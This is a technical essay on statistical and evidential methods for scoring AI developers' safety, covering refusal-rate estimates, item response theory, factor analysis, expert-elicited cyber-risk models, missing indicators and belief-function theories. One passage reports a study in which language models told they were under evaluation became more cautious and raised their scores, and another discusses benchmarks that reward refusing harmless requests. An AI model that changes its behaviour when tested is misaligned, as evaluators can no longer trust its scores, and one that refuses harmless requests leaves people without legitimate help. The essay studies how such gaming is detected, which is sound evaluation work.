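The original score of 92 doesn't show how many prompts it is based on. If the model had refused 46 of 50 prompts, the score would still be 92, but the probability that its true refusal rate is at least 0.90 would be only 0.59. The same would be true if the 500 prompts were 50 requests in ten near-identical versions each, because the model would probably treat all ten alike. The beta calculation assumes that every prompt is an independent draw, so prompts that share a template can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

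The probability also depends heavily on the cut-off. It drops to 0.46 if the required rate is 0.92, and to below 0.01 if the required rate is 0.95. The prior matters as well, despite the 500 prompts. A sceptic who started from Beta(10, 10), which is centred on a rate of one half, would end with a mean of 0.904 instead of 0.918. The estimated rate shifts only slightly, but the probability of meeting the requirement falls from 0.93 to 0.63 because the estimate is so close to the cut-off. An index that published such a probability would also have to publish the prior and the cut-off.

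### Where the 0.372 comes from

Suppose that experts have studied the developer's reports and give a probability of 0.40 that its testing would pass under standard S. This need not match the reviewers' rating of 60, since the experts are answering a different question. If the two propositions are independent, meaning that learning the truth of one would not change the probability of the other, the probability that both hold is their product:

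0.93 × 0.40 = 0.372

Independence is doubtful here. A company that takes care over refusals probably takes care over testing too, which would make the joint probability higher. Whatever the dependence, though, the probability that propositions A and B both hold must lie within these limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

For the developer, the joint probability is between 0.33 and 0.40. It can't exceed the 0.40 for testing alone. It also can't be more than 0.07 below that, because the refusal requirement has a 0.07 probability of failing.

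The range is narrow only because there are two propositions and one of them is nearly certain. If ten propositions each had a probability of 0.93, the probability that all of them hold would be 0.48 if they were independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.93 without that assumption. For 37 such propositions, as many as the AI Safety Index has indicators, the assumption about dependence largely determines the answer, because independence gives 0.07 while the bounds are 0 and 0.93.

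The 0.372 measures how confident someone is that the developer meets two requirements, so it isn't comparable with the average of 76 or the fuzzy score of 42, which rate the developer's practices. A second developer might have testing that reviewers rate 95 and a model that refused 89 percent of a million prompts. Its average would be 92, but its probability of meeting both requirements would be practically 0. Adding requirements to an index can lower a joint probability but never raise it, whereas an average can move either way. The first developer's probability would rise to 0.93 if it passed its audit, assuming independence, and drop to 0 if it failed.

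To get back to a scale from 0 to 100, somebody has to decide what each outcome is worth. Suppose a regulator gives 100 points for meeting both requirements, 60 for refusals alone, 30 for testing alone and 0 for neither. The expected score, assuming independence, is:

0.372 × 100 + 0.558 × 60 + 0.028 × 30 = 71.5

This number is at least comparable with other scores out of 100, but it rests on the regulator's points, which probability theory cannot supply.

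### Inferring a common quantity from correlations

Many indicators have no audit or repeat test that could settle them. Latent variable models offer a way to combine such indicators without ground truth. They treat the indicators as imperfect signs of a quantity that nobody observes, and infer it from the way the indicators rise and fall together across many developers or language models. In factor analysis, the relation between indicator j and the hidden factor f is a straight line:

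x_j = λ_j × f + e_j

Here λ_j is the loading, which measures how strongly the indicator reflects the factor, and e_j is an error. If the indicators and the factor all have a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Suppose three indicators have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The only loadings that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or the same values with all the signs reversed, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst thus learns how reliable each indicator is without checking it against the truth. This method works only if the factor is the sole reason the indicators vary together.

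Item response theory applies the same idea to single test questions, or items, that a test-taker passes or fails. Psychologists developed it for exams. The usual version for safety benchmarks has two parameters per item:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ now stands for the language model's hidden ability instead of its refusal rate. The difficulty b is the ability at which a safe response has a probability of one half, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. A language model one unit above an item's difficulty responds safely with probability 0.73 if a is 1, and 0.95 if a is 3. When several language models answer the same items, their ranking depends on how many safe responses they give, with each response weighted by the item's discrimination. Two models that each fail 40 of 500 prompts can therefore receive different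 scores.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, so a single safety ability leaves out about half of the differences. Two factors explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. Statistical criteria gave different results on whether to include the third factor, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the finding that there are at least two factors robust.

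They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but caution that these names only summarise which benchmarks go together. Some of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, falls under truthfulness. AdvBench, another refusal test, falls under contextual harm with a health benchmark. Those two are the only benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching strings of text. Factor analysis can't distinguish a shared property of the language models from a shared flaw in the tests, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

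The refusal factor shows that a statistically coherent average can reward the wrong behaviour. A model scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on either of the first two tend to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. When the researchers averaged the three benchmarks, a ranking based on 25 well-chosen items correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. The reversed composite is easier to estimate because all its parts measure strictness, but it also rises when a model refuses harmless requests. The researchers accept that any combined score involves a choice about how to value the two kinds of refusal.

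The hidden ability, θ, is also relative to the group of models being scored. The calculation places the average language model near 0, so a θ of 1 means roughly one standard deviation above that average. The safest model in a dangerous group would therefore still get a high score. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* and describe both θ and the plain pass rate as summaries of behaviour "rather than correctness against a ground truth".

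Unlike a plain pass rate, the formula gives a probability for every pattern of answers, so a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones stands out even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling language models that they were under evaluation and should be extremely cautious. When the models followed this instruction on only some of the items, the check for unlikely patterns flagged 80 to 100 percent of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. When they became more cautious on every item, it flagged only 35 percent. This uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, so a developer could raise its model's score by making the model more cautious during the test. Comparing the result with the model's earlier scores caught most of these cases.

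### The inferred quantity may be capability

These calculations don't show that the common factor is safety. If more capable language models do better on most of the indicators, the factor may be general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this effect in *Safetywashing* (2024), using a method close to factor analysis. They extracted one capability component from 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. This component explained about 71 percent of the variance in the scores. They then compared it with benchmarks that researchers used as evidence of safety. One of these, MT-Bench, rates conversations by how well they match human preferences, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with capability.

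*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a benchmark for AI agents, which act through software tools, measures safety or just capability depends on the scoring formula. In the R-Judge benchmark, language models decide whether recorded agent actions were unsafe. The average of their accuracy on unsafe records and their accuracy on harmless records correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while their accuracy on harmless records alone correlated at only 0.16.

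Capability can also lower a safety score. AgentHarm gives an agent a lower safety score the more of a harmful task it completes, whether or not it refuses, so an agent too weak to finish the task looks safe. In Wang and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, 0.89, probably partly because it was unable to complete some of the tasks. It had the second-lowest score on a test of hard science questions.

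A correlation with capability doesn't by itself disqualify an indicator. Recognising a dangerous request takes some understanding, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. But a company's safety score should not rise just because it trained a larger model, so analysts can measure capability separately and remove its contribution. After Wang and colleagues did this, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is uncertain evidence about compliance only.

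Small groups make such correlations unreliable. With seven language models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A standard test for the number of factors found none in their data. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so a factor analysis of its 37 indicators would mostly fit noise. Factor analysis suits benchmarks with hundreds of language models much better than ratings of company conduct.

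### Estimating reviewers' errors from their disagreements

When several reviewers judge the same companies, the hidden quantity can be the correct verdict. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the right answer. Applied to reviewers, the probability of all the verdicts on one company is:

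P(verdicts) = Σ_t p_t × Π_r π_r(t, x_r)

Here p_t is the share of companies whose true class is t, x_r is the verdict of reviewer r, and π_r(t, x_r) is the probability that this reviewer gives that verdict when the true class is t. A computer starts with a guess at the true classes, often the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

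A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose that reviewers answer only "pass" or "fail" and that each has the same accuracy q on both kinds of company. For reviewers r and s:

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2q_r − 1) × (2q_s − 1)

This has the same form as the product of loadings in factor analysis, so three reviewers are again enough. If Anna agrees with Ben on 58 percent of companies and with Carla on 58 percent, while Ben and Carla agree on 52 percent, then Anna's accuracy is 0.9 and the others' are 0.6 each. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would fit equally well, so the method also needs the assumption that reviewers are mostly better than chance. If Anna then passes a company that Ben and Carla fail, and half of all companies deserve to pass, the odds of a true pass are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The estimated probability of a true pass is therefore 0.8, although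 the majority verdict is "fail".

The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they share errors, it can overestimate their accuracy. Suppose Ben and Carla rely on the same misleading press reports and agree on 95 percent of companies, while each still agrees with Anna on 58 percent. The formula then gives Ben and Carla an accuracy of 0.97 and Anna 0.58, even if the true values are still 0.6 for Ben and Carla and 0.9 for Anna. The method also needs many cases, because with nine companies the difference between 58 and 52 percent agreement is about half a company.

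Vagueness is a deeper problem for Dawid and Skene's model because the model treats every disagreement as a mistake by somebody. If reviewers grade how "robust" a company's testing is and one of them sets a higher bar, the model will count her stricter reading as a high error rate. It is therefore better suited to verdicts on whether a company met a published standard than to letter grades such as those in the AI Safety Index.

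### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network combines test results with expert probabilities and states explicitly how they depend on one another. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from a variable to those that depend on it directly. Each node needs probabilities only for each combination of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead to it. The probability of any complete set of values is the product over all nodes:

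P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π P(x_i | parents of x_i)

The invented developer's two propositions could share one parent, whether its management gives safety a high priority. Suppose experts give this a probability of 0.5. If it is true, the testing passes with probability 0.70 and the refusal rate is high enough with probability 0.98. If it is false, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.88. Overall, testing still passes with probability 0.40 and refusals still meet the requirement with probability 0.93, but both now hold with probability:

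0.5 × 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.387

This is slightly above the 0.372 obtained by assuming independence and within the earlier bounds. In the network, evidence about one indicator also changes the probabilities of others. If the testing passed an audit, the probability that management gives safety a high priority would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, and the probability of sufficient refusals would rise from 0.93 to about 0.97. Modeling dependence this way requires agreeing on three invented numbers for every indicator pair of this kind, while the simple product needed none.

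*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends using Bayesian networks to set numerical limits on the cyber risk from AI. Benchmarks and red teaming (attacks by testers) would provide the evidence for the networks' nodes.

### A risk model for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, follows the example of nuclear power, where engineers estimate the risk of an accident by working through the chain of failures that would cause it. Each model estimates the expected damage per year from four factors:

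expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and gaining control of more accounts. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. They first used incident data and expert review to estimate the factors for a world without useful AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

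The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, with a group discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its estimates.

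A computer then turned the answers into beta distributions and drew values from them thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw used a single expert's estimates for all the factors. This kept a pessimist's high numbers together, and the spread of the final result included both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

The method can miscalculate the probability that all steps succeed. The exact calculation uses the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, but Murray and colleagues asked experts to consider only the previous step. They argue that this is equivalent because the attack needs every step. That is true if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones, but not for every set of necessary steps. Suppose three steps each succeed half the time, the first and third always succeed or fail together,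 and the second is independent of both. All three then succeed with probability 0.25, but considering only the previous step gives 0.125. Experts who took "the previous step succeeded" to mean that everything so far had succeeded would avoid the error.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts expected AI tools to cause attackers some friction in these two scenarios, but part of the decrease comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With values of 10, 20 and 100, it is about 32. If a simulated expert keeps the 20 but narrows the range to 10 to 30, the mean falls to 20. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often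 gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the expected damage even where the best guess hardly changed.

On the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by 6 percent on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying estimates makes such gaps larger. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70 percent lower, their product would be 97 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates were not obviously reliable either. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's also did not consistently give wider ranges.

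No record of attacks is complete enough to show which group was closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing the numbers still helps because experts can see which factor they disagree about. For example, two experts might trace the gap between their damage estimates to the number of attackers each assumed. Letter grades lack this advantage, since two reviewers who give a company a C and a D may never discover why they disagree.

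The nine models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they got around its safeguards or because they modified an open-weight model. A developer's refusal rate, testing and weight security therefore have no effect on the result. Rating a developer this way would require adding a node for the probability that an attacker gains such access. The 460 refusals could help estimate part of that probability, but experts would have to guess at the risk of theft while the developer keeps its weight security secret.

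## What to do with an indicator nobody has measured

The scores of 76, 42 and 0.372 leave out the developer's weight security because the developer has not disclosed it. Any single number used to fill the gap is an assumption, and a company that knows the assumption can work out whether withholding the information would raise its score. The alternative is to calculate the score across the values the indicator could take and report a range.

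### Why the value is missing

An indicator may be unmeasured because nobody has run the test. For example, a new model may have no independent benchmark results on the day of its release, and the remedy is to test it. In other cases the company knows the value but withholds it, as developers usually do with weight security. An audit or a legal duty to disclose would help. Nobody can yet observe some indicators, such as whether a company's strategy would control AI systems that do not exist. Weight security is also partly unobservable. The developer knows which controls it has in place, but not whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service, and an undetected theft would leave no record.

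Statisticians call a value missing at random if, given the data they do have, the chance that it is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Test results lost to a server fault would roughly qualify. Withheld values usually aren't missing at random, because companies have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. Suppose ten companies would score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 for weight security, and those below 50 don't disclose their scores. The six that disclose average 75 and the four that don't average 25. Filling the gaps with the published average would overrate those four by 50 points on average. Untested indicators can have the same bias, since a company may avoid a test it expects its model to fail.

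If readers assigned every company that didn't disclose an indicator the average score of that group, the best company in the group would gain by disclosing. The next best would then gain too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that companies can disclose credibly and with little harm to themselves, but details of security controls can help a thief. A company with excellent security may therefore have a good reason to stay silent, so silence is weaker evidence of poor security than it would be of, say, a poor refusal rate.

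### What each treatment rewards

With three equally weighted indicators, the developer's average is (92 + 60 + s) / 3, where s is the rating for weight security. The method for handling an unknown s determines when the developer benefits from disclosing it.

| Treatment of weight security | Average | Disclosure raises the score if the true rating is |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 76 | above 76 |
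| Enter 50 | 67.3 | above 50 |
| Enter 0 | 50.7 | above 0 |
| Show the range | 50.7 to 84 | (depends on which end readers use) |

Entering zero for an unmeasured indicator gives companies the strongest incentive to disclose, but it makes a company with good, secret security look the same as one with none. It may also push companies to reveal details they should keep secret, or to publish impressive policies they don't follow. Entering the full range from 0 to 100 avoids falsely implying that a company with secret security has none. If readers judge by the low end of the range, companies have the same incentive to disclose as with zero, but if readers judge by the high end, disclosing any rating below 100 makes a company look worse.

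Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, combines several of these treatments in the AI Pluralism Index, which rates how far the people affected by AI can influence its development and use. The index has four equally weighted groups of indicators: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Coders search for public evidence on each indicator and give it a value from 0 to 1 or mark it "Unknown". If k of a group's n indicators have values, and these add up to T, then:

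- known-only score = T / k
- lower bound = T / n (every Unknown counts as 0)
- upper bound = (T + n − k) / n (every Unknown counts as 1)
- coverage = k / n

Each overall score is the average over the four groups. If all the invented developer's indicators are treated as one group, the formulas give a known-only score of 76, a lower bound of 50.7, an upper bound of 84 and coverage of 67 percent. The width of the range always equals the share of unknown indicators, which is one third here.

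In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with coverage of about 40 percent. Anthropic followed with 0.20 and about 28 percent, and the median coverage was near 18 percent. If each company's coverage were the same in all four groups, OpenAI's range would run from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the ranking could easily change if the missing values were known. The results chart shows coverage beside each known-only score, so a careful reader has some warning of this.

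Mushkani recommends the lower bound for buyers and for safety-critical uses, together with minimum levels for each group and for coverage. For researchers, Mushkani recommends reporting the known-only score with the full range. The known-only score is labelled in the index as the midpoint of that range, but it is generally not the midpoint. For example, the developer's known-only score is 76, while the midpoint of the developer's range is 67.3.

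A more serious problem is that the scoring guide for graded indicators assigns 0 to "no evidence", while the formulas would treat it as Unknown. If a coder followed the guide when scoring the developer's weight security, the known-only score would fall from 76 to 50.7 and coverage would rise to 100 percent without any new evidence.

The index accepts only public evidence. It gives no credit for private assurances or documents under a confidentiality agreement, but it does credit independent audits with public findings. Under the same rule in a safety index, a developer could earn points for the security of its model weights by having an auditor publish a verdict without the details a thief could use. Mushkani concedes that companies could still game the index with documents that don't match their practice.

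### Why 0.5 does not express ignorance

The fuzzy and probabilistic scores also need a value for weight security, and 0.5 looks neutral. In the fuzzy system, rule 1 now requires all three indicators to be strong, and rule 2 applies if any of them is weak. With a membership of 0.5 for security, rule 1 fires at min(0.84, 0.20, 0.5) = 0.20 and rule 2 at max(0.16, 0.80, 0.5) = 0.80, so the score stays at 42. In the probabilistic system, a probability of 0.5 that security meets its requirement gives:

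0.93 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.186

The probability is now 0.186, half of the earlier 0.372. The fuzzy score doesn't change because testing is still the weakest indicator. Security affects the fuzzy score only if security's membership in "strong" is below 0.20, and the score then falls gradually to 30. Over all possible values of security, the fuzzy score ranges from 30 to 42 and the probability, assuming independence, ranges from 0 to 0.372.

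Neither value of 0.5 represents a lack of knowledge. A membership of 0.5 means that somebody examined the security and found that it fits "strong" halfway. On the developer's scale, where membership in "strong" rises from 0 at a rating of 50 to 1 at a rating of 100, that is a rating of 75. An analyst who entered the middle rating, 50, for security that nobody had measured would get a membership of 0 and a score of 30.

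An analyst might assign a probability of 0.5 to a requirement nobody has measured, or to a coin that landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, so the same number can reflect either no data or a lot of it. The number also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Equal probabilities for "secure" and "insecure" give 0.5, but three equal categories, with "partly secure" added, reduce the probability of "secure" to one third and the joint probability to 0.124.

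### Lower and upper probabilities

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, argues that nobody should have to state a precise probability when there is little information. Someone who faces an urn of coloured balls, and knows nothing else about it, has no good basis for any particular probability that the first ball will be red. Walley describes such uncertainty with two prices for a ticket that pays 1 if event A happens. The lower probability of A is the most that a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least for which the person would sell it. Between the two prices, the person is not committed to either. The prices satisfy:

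upper(A) = 1 − lower(not A)

Heads on a well-tested fair coin has a lower and an upper probability of 0.5, while an event about which a person knows nothing has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

For most problems, Walley rejects reading the two numbers as limits on an unknown true probability, because often no true probability exists. For example, an analyst who knows nothing about a developer's weight security may have no exact degree of belief about it.

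This approach can use judgements that are too rough to settle on a single probability. Suppose someone thinks that a football team probably won't win, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probability of a win then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3. Maximum entropy, a common method for choosing a single set of probabilities, gives 1/3 to each result. Walley points out that the method would produce the same probabilities for someone who knew nothing about the match.

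Ordinary words can serve as evidence too. Walley suggests translating "very probable" as a lower probability of 0.75 and "has a good chance" as a range from 0.4 to 0.85, based on studies of how people use such terms. If an auditor said only that the developer's security very probably met the standard, the range for all three requirements would narrow from 0–0.372 to 0.279–0.372, still assuming independence.

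### Possibility and necessity

Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets, also proposed possibility theory, in 1978. A possibility distribution π assigns each value a number from 0, for impossible, to 1, for entirely possible. At least one value must have a possibility of 1. The possibility Π and the necessity N of a statement A are:

Π(A) = max π(x) over all x for which A is true

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Total ignorance means every value has a possibility of 1. The statement that the developer's security rates above 60 then has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

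Possibility theory gives the membership functions of fuzzy logic a second use. The function strong(x) measures how well the word "strong" fits a known rating x. If an analyst knows only that an auditor called the security "strong", the same function can give the possibility of each rating. A rating of 60 or less then has a possibility of at most (60 − 50) / 50 = 0.2, so a rating above 60 has a necessity of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Necessity and possibility are mathematically a special kind of lower and upper probability.

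Possibility measures cannot represent much of the evidence in a safety index. Either a statement or its negation must have a possibility of 1, so they cannot express a probability of 0.93 that the refusal requirement is met and 0.07 that it is not. The necessity of "A and B" always equals the smaller of their separate necessities, even when the evidence for A and B is independent. Walley considers two witnesses who report separate events, each with a credibility of one half. Possibility theory gives 0.5 as the lower probability that both events happened, but three other methods, which treat the reports as independent, give 0.25.

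### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in the 1970s, can express both conflicting and missing evidence. It distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possible answers. For a requirement, mass can go to "met", to "not met", or to the set containing both, in which case it is uncommitted. The belief in a statement A counts only the mass that supports it, and the plausibility counts all the mass that doesn't contradict it:

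Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all sets B that overlap with A

An unreliable witness is a simple source of such masses. Suppose an auditor reports that the developer's security meets the standard, and there is a 0.7 probability that she inspected it. The mass on "met" is then 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is uncommitted, because a report made without an inspection is not evidence of bad security. The belief that the standard is met is 0.7, and its plausibility is 1.

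For the invented developer without such an auditor, suppose the evidence is as follows:

| Requirement | Met | Not met | Uncommitted | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Testing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight security | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the three bodies of evidence are independent, the belief that the developer meets all three requirements is 0.93 × 0.3 × 0 = 0, and the plausibility is 0.93 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.465. This upper limit is higher than the earlier 0.372 because it includes the uncommitted 0.2 for testing, which might favour the developer. The experts' probability of 0.40 for testing is midway between the belief of 0.3 and the plausibility of 0.5.

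The belief of 0 that the developer meets all three requirements mostly reflects the lack of any evidence on security. The belief that the developer fails at least one requirement is more informative. It is 1 − 0.465 = 0.535, and comes from the evidence against testing and refusals. The auditor's positive report on security would raise the belief that all three requirements are met from 0 to 0.195. It would leave the plausibility at 0.465, because only negative evidence could reduce that number.

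### Zadeh's counterexample

Dempster's rule combines two sources that address the same question, such as two auditors of one company. It multiplies their masses, gives each product to the answers that both sources allow, throws out the contradictory products and rescales the rest:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A

Here K is the sum of the contradictory products. Zadeh showed that the rule can fail badly, using the example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) calculates that the contradictory products add up to 0.9999. The only remaining product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the tumour, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. The rule therefore treats the tumour as certain, although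 both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million. In a safety index, if one reviewer were 99 percent sure of a B, another were 99 percent sure of a D, and each left 1 percent for an F, the combined result would be a certain F.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gives the other's diagnosis no chance, so if both are completely reliable, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule would give the same answer with equal starting probabilities if the two opinions were independent evidence. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) notes that the rule assumes reliable experts. It also describes discounting, which moves part of each source's mass to "uncommitted" before combining. If each doctor is 90 percent reliable, the combined mass on the tumour falls from 1 to about 0.01. Meningitis and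 concussion get about 0.47 each, and 0.05 remains uncommitted. Another version of the rule skips the rescaling and keeps K as a measure of contradiction.

In 2005, R. Haenni also defended the rule. *Zadeh Example*, a worked calculation for statistical software, cites his reply and favours meningitis or concussion over a tumour by 50 to 1. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example, and that his first solution fails if the patient can have only one of the three conditions. The rival theory's supporters prefer to divide each contradictory product among the answers that produced it, in proportion to their masses. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* recommends one such rule, PCR5. Applied to Zadeh's doctors, it gives meningitis and concussion almost 0.5 each and the tumour about 0.0003.

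*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* uses possibility theory instead, but its solution gives the tumour both a possibility and a necessity of 0.01. This is impossible in standard possibility theory, where any statement with a necessity above 0 must have a possibility of 1.

Discounting seems the best of these replies for a safety index, because auditors make mistakes and the index's publishers can state how reliable they assume auditors to be. But someone has to choose the discount. According to *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, no theory establishes in advance whether a result of the rule can be trusted.

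Walley's example is more worrying because it involves no disagreement between experts. A process draws a number from 1 to 10,000. With probability 0.99 every number is equally likely, and with probability 0.01 the number comes from some unknown distribution. Under Dempster's rule for updating on new evidence, seeing any number lowers the probability of the equal-chance process from 0.99 to below 0.01. Someone who followed the rule would pay up to 0.99 for a bet on the equal-chance process before the draw and sell it for about 0.01 afterward, a certain loss. Using the rule amounts to assuming that the unknown distribution was certain to produce the number that came up. Walley's own method avoids the loss, but it only puts the probability of the equal-chance process between about 0.01 and 1, a range too wide to be much use.

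Zadeh's problem doesn't arise in the calculation for the developer because the three sources address different requirements. It would arise if, for example, an auditor praised the developer's security and a former employee called it poor.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, expresses the same kind of evidence as an opinion with four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability that the statement would have without any specific evidence, and it determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the statement:

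expected probability = b + a × u

The developer's testing has b = 0.3, d = 0.5 and u = 0.2, so a base rate of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.40. Its weight security has b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1, which gives 0.5. As before, 0.5 alone doesn't show that there is no evidence behind it, but the full opinion does. The base rate can also reflect what a company's silence suggests. If past audits had found that only one in five silent companies met the standard, a would be 0.2, and the joint probability would be 0.93 × 0.40 × 0.2, or about 0.074.

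The usual conversion from test counts to an opinion turns r successes and s failures into b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2). If a model refused 460 of 500 harmful requests, the opinion that it will refuse the next one has an uncertainty of only 0.004. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.918, which matches the mean of the earlier beta distribution.

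Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, used both theories in a chatbot that compares how far a person trusts it with how far the evidence supports that trust. They used Dempster-Shafer theory with PCR5 for the evidence about the system and subjective logic for the person's trust. The software then reduced each to a single number and gave a warning if the gap exceeded a threshold. After 144 logged steps in 15 sessions, they found that the system had started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence relevant to the task, and that stricter thresholds for riskier tasks had not made its responses sensitive to risk. They attributed both faults to comparing two single numbers and concluded that the system should compare the underlying evidence instead.

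The system's score was the midpoint between belief and plausibility, which can be the same for a system with no evidence as for one with strong evidence on both sides. For the invented developer, the midpoint for meeting all three requirements is (0 + 0.465) / 2, or about 0.233. Taking the midpoint for each requirement first and then multiplying gives 0.93 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.186. The theory allows both methods, so reducing the range to a single number requires an arbitrary choice that keeping the range avoids. The masses can also be arbitrary. In the chatbot study, an observer labelled each event as good or bad for trust and rated its severity, and a formula with fixed starting values turned the labels and ratings into masses.

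### Whether wide ranges are useful

Suppose a model refuses 99.9 percent of all harmful requests, and an analyst wants to know how often it refuses harmful requests in Welsh. The overall refusal rate alone gives an interval of 0 to 100 percent, because if fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests are in Welsh, the model could answer every one of them. Critics complain that interval methods are often too vague to support a decision, and their case is strongest in examples like this, where a precise answer seems close at hand. Walley uses an abstract version of this example to argue that a narrower answer would have to contain an unstated assumption. If the analyst adds the assumption that at least 1 percent of harmful requests are in Welsh, the model must refuse at least 90 percent of those. Similarly, an analyst who can defend a minimum rating of 30 for the developer's security could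 raise the low end of the developer's average from 50.7 to 60.7.

A wide range can also settle a decision. If a buyer requires a probability of at least 0.5 that the developer meets all three requirements, the developer fails however good its security is, because the probability can't exceed 0.372. Even the Dempster-Shafer plausibility of 0.465 is too low. A fuzzy score of at most 42 would also fail a pass mark of 50. If the buyer requires only 0.2, the decision depends on security, and the buyer can ask for evidence that makes the security requirement at least 54 percent likely to hold.

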